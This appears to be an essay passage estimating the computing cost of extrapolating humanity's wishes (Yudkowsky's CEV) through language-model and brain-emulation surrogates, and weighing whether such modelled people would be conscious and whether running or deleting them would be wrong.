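A language model trained on a diary, an example from Zanichelli and colleagues, can imitate the diarist's writing style and repeat her opinions, but it will probably fail in situations unlike those she wrote about.

Suppose the diary's author often writes that criminals deserve whatever they get. She may believe this because someone robbed her as a child, or because her father used to say it and she has never thought it through. Ten years of reflection might strengthen the opinion in the first case and end it in the second, but the diary could be the same in both, so it may not contain enough information to predict how her opinion would change.

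Surrogates' guesses might only have to be right on average, but most of the errors that researchers have measured, such as excessive conformity, point the same way in nearly every simulated person, so averaging would not cancel them out. Language models may still be able to predict how often each sort of person changes their mind, because they learn from many memoirs and arguments in which people do. Yudkowsky also thought an AI might predict some wishes of a whole population much more reliably than those of one person.

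### Detail only where it matters

The AI could use simpler models most of the time and detailed ones when a person faces something important. If it ran a spiking network of each person for one hour per subjective year and a language model for the rest, the total would be about 1.5 × 10^33 FLOP, almost 9,000 times less than the reference case.

Switching between the two would be difficult. After twelve years as a language model, Fred would have memories of those years only as text, and the AI would have to work out how the experiences would have changed his synapses. Mixing levels of detail within one brain model is easier. For example, the AI could include the chemistry only at the one synapse in a thousand where lasting changes are under way. That would reduce the computation from 10^25 FLOP per subjective second, for a full chemical model, to about 10^22.

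The AI could find out where detail matters by running a few people on both the simpler and the more detailed model. If the two models' conclusions differ no more than those of two detailed runs, the extra detail adds only random variation. Guan and colleagues did a simple version of this test with 10,000 agents. They varied the share of the language model's work done by their small network from none to all, and the opinion curves kept the same general shape. But their system can only send a set proportion of conversations to the larger model, and can't select the important ones.

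### What people have in common

Much of the work looks repetitive, since billions of people would learn the same facts and hear the same arguments. Guan and colleagues store the language model's responses and reuse them in similar situations. An AI could also group people by type. Modelling 10,000 typical people in detail, each representing 830,000 people, would take 1.6 × 10^31 FLOP.

It is hard to find types that predict how people think. In the study by Park and colleagues, predicting people's answers from their age, sex, race and politics was only about one percentage point more accurate than guessing the most common answer. Types based on long interviews would work better, but then the AI would have to interview everyone, and it may find that people don't fall into 10,000 groups.

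Detailed brain models can share even less. The AI could store one generic brain and a list of how each person's brain differs from it, which might save memory. It would still have to calculate each person's brain activity separately, because even small differences between brains grow chaotically.

The extreme case is to model one person, which takes 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP for 51 years. Yudkowsky was willing to consider extrapolating an idealised generic human, or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people, if CEV failed. He did not suggest this as a way to save computing, and it gives up the idea that humanity's actual wishes decide the outcome.

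### Predicting the result without running the process

You can sometimes know how a long process ends without carrying it out. For example, the product of a million threes ends in 1, because the last digits of successive powers of three repeat in the order 3, 9, 7, 1 and a million is divisible by four. Fred's choice between the two boxes is a similar case.

de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that many values are predictable in this way because people want most things for the sake of other things. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom. In his account, the value of an outcome is its value for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. Suppose Miriam puts the badness of having flu at 100 and thinks a vaccine cuts her risk from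 10% to 4%. The vaccine is then worth 6 to her, if she doesn't mind the injection. If she learned that it didn't work, its value would fall to zero, and the AI could work that out with a few multiplications.

This covers much of what Yudkowsky meant by "knew more". It also works for unprecedented events, for which, as de Font-Reaulx points out, statistical methods have no past cases to learn from. But the calculation takes Miriam's basic values as given. Long reflection might change those too, and his formula doesn't predict how.

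Christiano went further and defined a process of reflection that nobody has to run. His definition starts with a mathematical model of a person, fitted to data about their brain. It places the modelled person in an ideal setting with practically unlimited time and computing power, and makes the AI's goal whatever that person finally decides. The decision is fixed but unknown, like a distant digit of pi, and the AI acts on its best estimate of it. For example, the AI could be almost certain that the person wouldn't ask for a solar system full of paperclips. Christiano doesn't consider the scheme an adequate solution to controlling AI.

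This kind of reasoning is most convincing where the answer is obvious. The AI could rule out disasters with very little computing, and Yudkowsky thought people's wishes were most likely to agree on the most obvious needs. It is much harder to deduce what people would conclude about punishment, or about how many new people to create. For some processes, the only way to learn the result may be to go through every step. If a superintelligent AI announced what humanity would think about punishment after 51 years, people would have no independent way to check it.

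### The savings compared

The table compares the main shortcuts with the reference case. All the figures are for 51 subjective years and a single run.

| Method | FLOP | Saving | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 2,650 people | 4.3 × 10^30 | 3 million times | Small groups, rare strong wishes, people's own society |
| 268 communities of 1,000 | 4.3 × 10^32 | 31,000 times | Contact with the rest of the world |
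| 10,000 typical people | 1.6 × 10^31 | 830,000 times | Differences between people of the same type |
| A language model of everyone | 1.3 × 10^31 | 1 million times | The causes of people's opinions, and evidence about how they would change |
| The same, with one hour of detailed modelling a year | 1.5 × 10^33 | 9,000 times | Continuity between the two kinds of model |
| Language models of 2,650 people | 4.3 × 10^24 | 3 trillion times | Everything lost by sampling and by imitation |
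| Deduction without a run | Unknown | Unknown | Any independent check of the answer |

Modelling 2,650 people with language models would take about 4% of the computing used to train a leading AI model. Any large AI company could do this today but would have little reason to trust the result.

The AI could make better use of the same methods by imitating everyone with language models, also modelling a small random sample in detail, and using the differences to correct the overall result. The sample can be smaller if the two models of a person usually give the same answer. If they differ on some proposition for 10% of people, about 1,660 detailed models would bring the estimate to within two percentage points at 99% confidence. If they differ for 2%, about 330 would be enough, and these would add only 4% to the computing.

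The detailed models would have to be good enough to serve as the standard, which means scanning those people's brains. People who had died could be scanned, but the dead aren't a random sample of the living. Imaging each brain would cost $200 billion or more, so 330 scans would cost at least $66 trillion.

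## Would the modelled people be conscious, and what follows for the cost?

A model detailed enough to show how Fred would reflect may itself be a person. If so, the reference case would create 8.3 billion people who live a total of 4.2 × 10^11 years, and it would end their lives when the program stopped. Nobody knows for certain whether such models would be conscious. Theories of consciousness still differ widely and, according to *Designing AI with Rights* (2020), show little sign of converging. But the possibility that the models would be conscious may limit which ones an AI should run, however much computing power it has.

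### Why an accurate model might be a person

In 2004, readers often asked Yudkowsky whether the modelled people would be conscious. He answered that he can imagine people, at least roughly, without creating new ones in his head. He sounded more worried in *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), where he compared predicting people with predicting planets. Astronomers got very accurate results only when they calculated the movement of a simplified Uranus from moment to moment, and the best predictions of people may likewise come from calculations that follow human thought step by step.

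Arbital's *Mindcrime* uses aeroplanes to make the same point. A rough model needs only a plane's shape, mass and engine power, but an engineer's model has to track the air over the wings, so it becomes more like a detailed simulation of flight. Simulated thinking may be real thinking, even though a simulated flight doesn't transport anyone, because a good enough model of Fred would answer yes when asked whether he is conscious, for much the same reasons as Fred.

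Arbital points out that the harm arises if the model is a person at all, even one who differs from Fred. A model that gets Fred's opinions wrong could still feel pain.

### Does the right computation suffice?

The worry rests on an assumption called substrate independence, which holds that a mind can run on silicon as well as on brain tissue if the computation has the right structure. In his simulation paper, Bostrom assumed only a fairly weak version, that copying a brain's processes in fine detail, for example neuron by neuron, would be enough for experience. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that sufficiently faithful brain emulations would be conscious.

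They cite the philosopher David Chalmers for supporting arguments. In one, surgeons replace someone's neurons one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes, and it is hard to believe that their experience fades while they go on sincerely describing it.

John Searle thought that consciousness depends on causal powers of the brain that a program lacks, just as a simulated storm lacks a real storm's power to make people wet. Integrated information theory gives another reason to doubt that the modelled people would be conscious. It ties consciousness to how a system's physical parts affect one another, so a perfect brain model on ordinary chips might have almost no consciousness, while the same model on brain-like hardware might have a lot. Bostrom and Shulman reject this theory because it separates consciousness from the psychological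 abilities that lead people to talk about it.

They also reject a 1981 argument by Ned Block, who imagined a machine that converses perfectly by looking up stored replies and has no intelligence. Block's argument has little bearing on brain emulations, which copy the inner process as well as the replies. It is a better reason to doubt that a chatbot imitating Fred has any experience.

If Searle was right, the AI could run models at any level of detail without harming anyone, and still learn from them what Fred would choose. If integrated information theory is right, avoiding brain-like hardware might be enough to prevent harm. But the AI would have to be very confident that the models weren't conscious, because even a 10% chance that they are gives an expected 4.2 × 10^10 years of experience, or five years for every person now alive.

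### How many lives

Bostrom's figures of 100 billion past lives of 50 years each give a total of about 5 × 10^12 years of human life so far. One run of the reference case would add about a twelfth of that. A hundred runs, to measure how much the results vary, would create 830 billion people, about eight times as many as have ever been born, with 4.2 × 10^13 years of experience.

A faster computer wouldn't reduce this, since the modelled people live through the same 51 years either way. Bostrom and Shulman think that even two identical runs contain twice as much experience as one.

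The amount of experience therefore depends on the number of people, the length of reflection and the number of runs. The level of detail mainly affects whether the models are conscious at all. Adding the brain's chemistry to a spiking network takes ten million times as much computing but doesn't increase the number of people modelled.

Fitting the models could create far more people, though for much less time. Running a thousand trials for each living person, each lasting one subjective day, would produce 8.3 trillion modelled people. Each might exist for only that day before the AI adjusted the model's parameters and started again. Yudkowsky had something like this in mind when he wrote of models that "die when they are disproven".

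### Mind crime

A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake. In an example from *The Interests of Digital Minds*, kicking over someone's pyramid of pebbles may wrong the person who built it, but presumably not the pebbles. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status. On that view, a model of Fred that had his psychology would matter about as much as Fred himself, whatever the model was made of.

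Bostrom uses "mind crime" for harm that an AI does to such beings inside its own thinking. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to his book, gives the example of an AI that simulates people to learn about psychology and then quickly destroys them. Nathan Rourke's 2025 book *Mind Crime* applies the term to any abuse, exploitation or suffering of digital minds, according to Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics teaching site.

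An extrapolation could easily involve a great deal of suffering. If the modelled people spent 1% of their time in severe pain or grief, they would suffer for more than four billion years in total. The AI could remove illness and bereavement from their world, but people's views on medicine, punishment or death depend partly on what they have suffered. People who had never lost anyone might reach different conclusions from those the AI was trying to predict.

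Getting consent would be just as awkward. Bostrom and Shulman hold that nobody should put an AI to work without its informed consent if it can give it. But if the AI doing the modelling told modelled Fred that he was part of a calculation about humanity's wishes, he would probably think about little else for years, and if it kept quiet it would be deceiving him. It could ask one copy of him and, if that copy agreed, run another from a state saved before the question. The first copy's answer would be good evidence of what the second would have said, but the second would still know nothing about it. Babies couldn't answer, and leaving out everyone who refused would bias the result towards people who don't mind being modelled.

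If the models are people, the AI would kill 8.3 billion people in the middle of their lives by deleting them at the end of the 51-year run.

Bostrom doubts that creating a human race is wrong, since we tend to see our own existence as very valuable. If the modelled lives were mostly happy, creating them might be a good thing. But this defence is partial because it does little to justify stopping the run, just as giving children life doesn't entitle parents to end it later.

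A commenter on *Superintelligence 12* goes further and counts an AI as a qualified success if it does this only until it matures, because the benefits of a safe AI would far outweigh the harm. Yudkowsky accepts that one could argue the future outweighs such deaths, but replies that anyone who would balk at killing a million people with a nuclear weapon should balk at this too. I think the benefits are a weak justification here, because the AI could get much of the same information in less harmful ways. Modelling a sample of 2,650 people in detail would involve about 135,000 years of experience, three million times less than modelling everyone.

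### A test for what is not a person

Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should check each model before running it, using what he calls a nonperson predicate. The check would return either "definitely not a person" or "don't know", and the AI would run only the models that got the first answer. The check could return "don't know" for any number of harmless programs, as long as it never returned "definitely not a person" for a person. The AI could combine several such checks, because one reliable "definitely not a person" is enough to clear a model.

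Ruling out consciousness in a model doesn't require a full theory of consciousness. If scientists knew one thing that every conscious system must have, the AI could safely run any model without it. A test that returns "don't know" for every model would be safe but useless, and Yudkowsky admitted in 2008 that he had no test better than a trivial one.

Arbital explains why a useful test is hard to find. A test can't approve a whole class of flexible programs, because almost any flexible program can contain another. Even a simulation of gravity could in principle contain a person, because a large enough gravitational system could form a computer that runs one. An AI looking for the most accurate model it is allowed to run would also tend to choose one that only just passes, where a mistake in the test is most likely to matter.

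The test also has to work without running the model, since running Fred to see whether he is conscious would already do the harm. A commenter on Arbital's page adds that a complicated enough analysis of Fred might itself contain a person.

Under CEV, the AI couldn't safely work out its own test for whether a model is conscious. It would normally settle a hard moral question by predicting what people would conclude after long reflection, but Arbital warns that predicting what people would say about consciousness after a thousand years of thought is unusually likely to create conscious models. Programmers would therefore have to answer at least part of the question beforehand, although Yudkowsky designed CEV so that they wouldn't have to settle moral questions for everyone else.

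### Models that are not people

Yudkowsky answered in 2004 that the AI could do without conscious models. He granted that this might limit how accurately the AI could predict individuals, but hoped that humanity's joint volition would remain tractable.

He also saw that the restriction might bias the results, prevent the extrapolation from starting, or even block particular moral questions, such as what counts as a conscious simulation. He asked readers to raise the problem again in a year.

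Bias is the more serious danger because a larger sample doesn't remove it. Suppose people change their minds about punishment mainly by vividly imagining what a prisoner feels. A model that leaves out whatever makes this possible could understate how much almost everyone's views would change. The AI could detect the error by comparing the model with detailed models of a few people, but it is trying to avoid running such detailed models.

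There may be no level of detail that is both trustworthy and safe. Fiala thought the spiking network was the coarsest level that could capture an individual, and Bostrom assumes that a model at about that level would be conscious. Coarser models might be conscious too. Arbital describes it as almost certain that a thinking being can be created without modelling individual neurons.

A table of survey answers is surely not a person, but language models are harder to judge. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward proposes agency, self-awareness and an understanding of other minds as necessary conditions for being a person, and finds the evidence on whether current systems meet them "surprisingly inconclusive". Bostrom and Shulman think that significant consciousness requires significant computation. This is mildly reassuring about a surrogate that uses a millionth as much computing as a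 spiking network, but they don't say how much computation is enough.

### Keeping the modelled people running

The AI could instead accept that its models are people and look after them. Bostrom and Shulman want digital minds to spend nearly all their time above the point where life becomes worth living, and never far below it. That requires at least a convincing environment, which adds only 0.06% to the computing in the reference case. Letting the modelled people go on living after the reflection ends would take much more computing.

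Another subjective century for everyone would take

8.3 × 10^9 people × 3.16 × 10^9 seconds × 10^18 FLOP per second ≈ 2.6 × 10^37 FLOP

Adding the original 51 years brings the total to 4.0 × 10^37 FLOP, about three times the reference case. If the AI had done a hundred runs and kept everyone from all of them, the total would be 4.0 × 10^39 FLOP.

Running 8.3 billion people in real time would take 3.6 million gigawatts at the efficiency of Colossus 2, more than a thousand times the world's average electricity generation in 2024. Near the Landauer limit, it would take about 24 gigawatts. At that efficiency, running the people from all hundred runs indefinitely would take about 2,400 gigawatts, well over half of the 2024 average.

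The AI could reduce the power needed by running the modelled people more slowly. At a hundredth of normal speed, one population would need 0.24 gigawatts near the Landauer limit, and the people in it wouldn't notice the difference. But a century for them would take 10,000 years of outside time, and somebody would have to maintain the machine throughout.

It could also save the models and restart them later. Bostrom and Shulman compare waking an emulation to recovering from a coma, and suggest that AI developers might reasonably spend around 0.1% of their budget on such storage. Saving everyone's final state as a spiking network takes 6.6 × 10^25 bytes per run. To use less storage, Bostrom and Shulman suggest keeping only what is needed to recreate the final state exactly, such as the starting state, the random numbers and the inputs. But recreating a modelled person's final state would mean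 running their 51 years again, including any suffering.

Modelled people who survived would also raise the question of whose wishes count. After a hundred runs, the modelled people would outnumber the living by a hundred to one. Yudkowsky would let the result of CEV extend citizenship to chimpanzees, and modelled humans would have at least as strong a claim to it. If the AI then extrapolated their volitions in the same way, it would create still more people.

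### Which limit comes first?

The table compares the AI chips that existed in March 2026 with computers close to the Landauer limit. It assumes one run for everyone and no plan to keep the modelled people alive.

| Kind of model | First limit with the chips of March 2026 | First limit near the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Accuracy, since the computing takes about 11 years | Accuracy |
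| Groups of neurons | Computing power (11,000 years) | Accuracy, and perhaps the moral objection |
| Spiking network | Computing power (11 million years) | The moral objection |
| Electrophysiology | Computing power (110 billion years) | The moral objection |
| Brain chemistry and proteins | Computing power | Energy on Earth, the moral objection beyond it |
| Single molecules | Computing power | Energy, even with the Sun's whole output |

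Computing power is the first obstacle for every kind of brain model today, so nobody yet has to decide whether running the reference case would be wrong. The objection already applies to smaller projects, such as modelling one person. One person's 51 years at the reference value take only about sixteen times as much computing as training a leading language model, so someone could model a single person long before anyone can model humanity.
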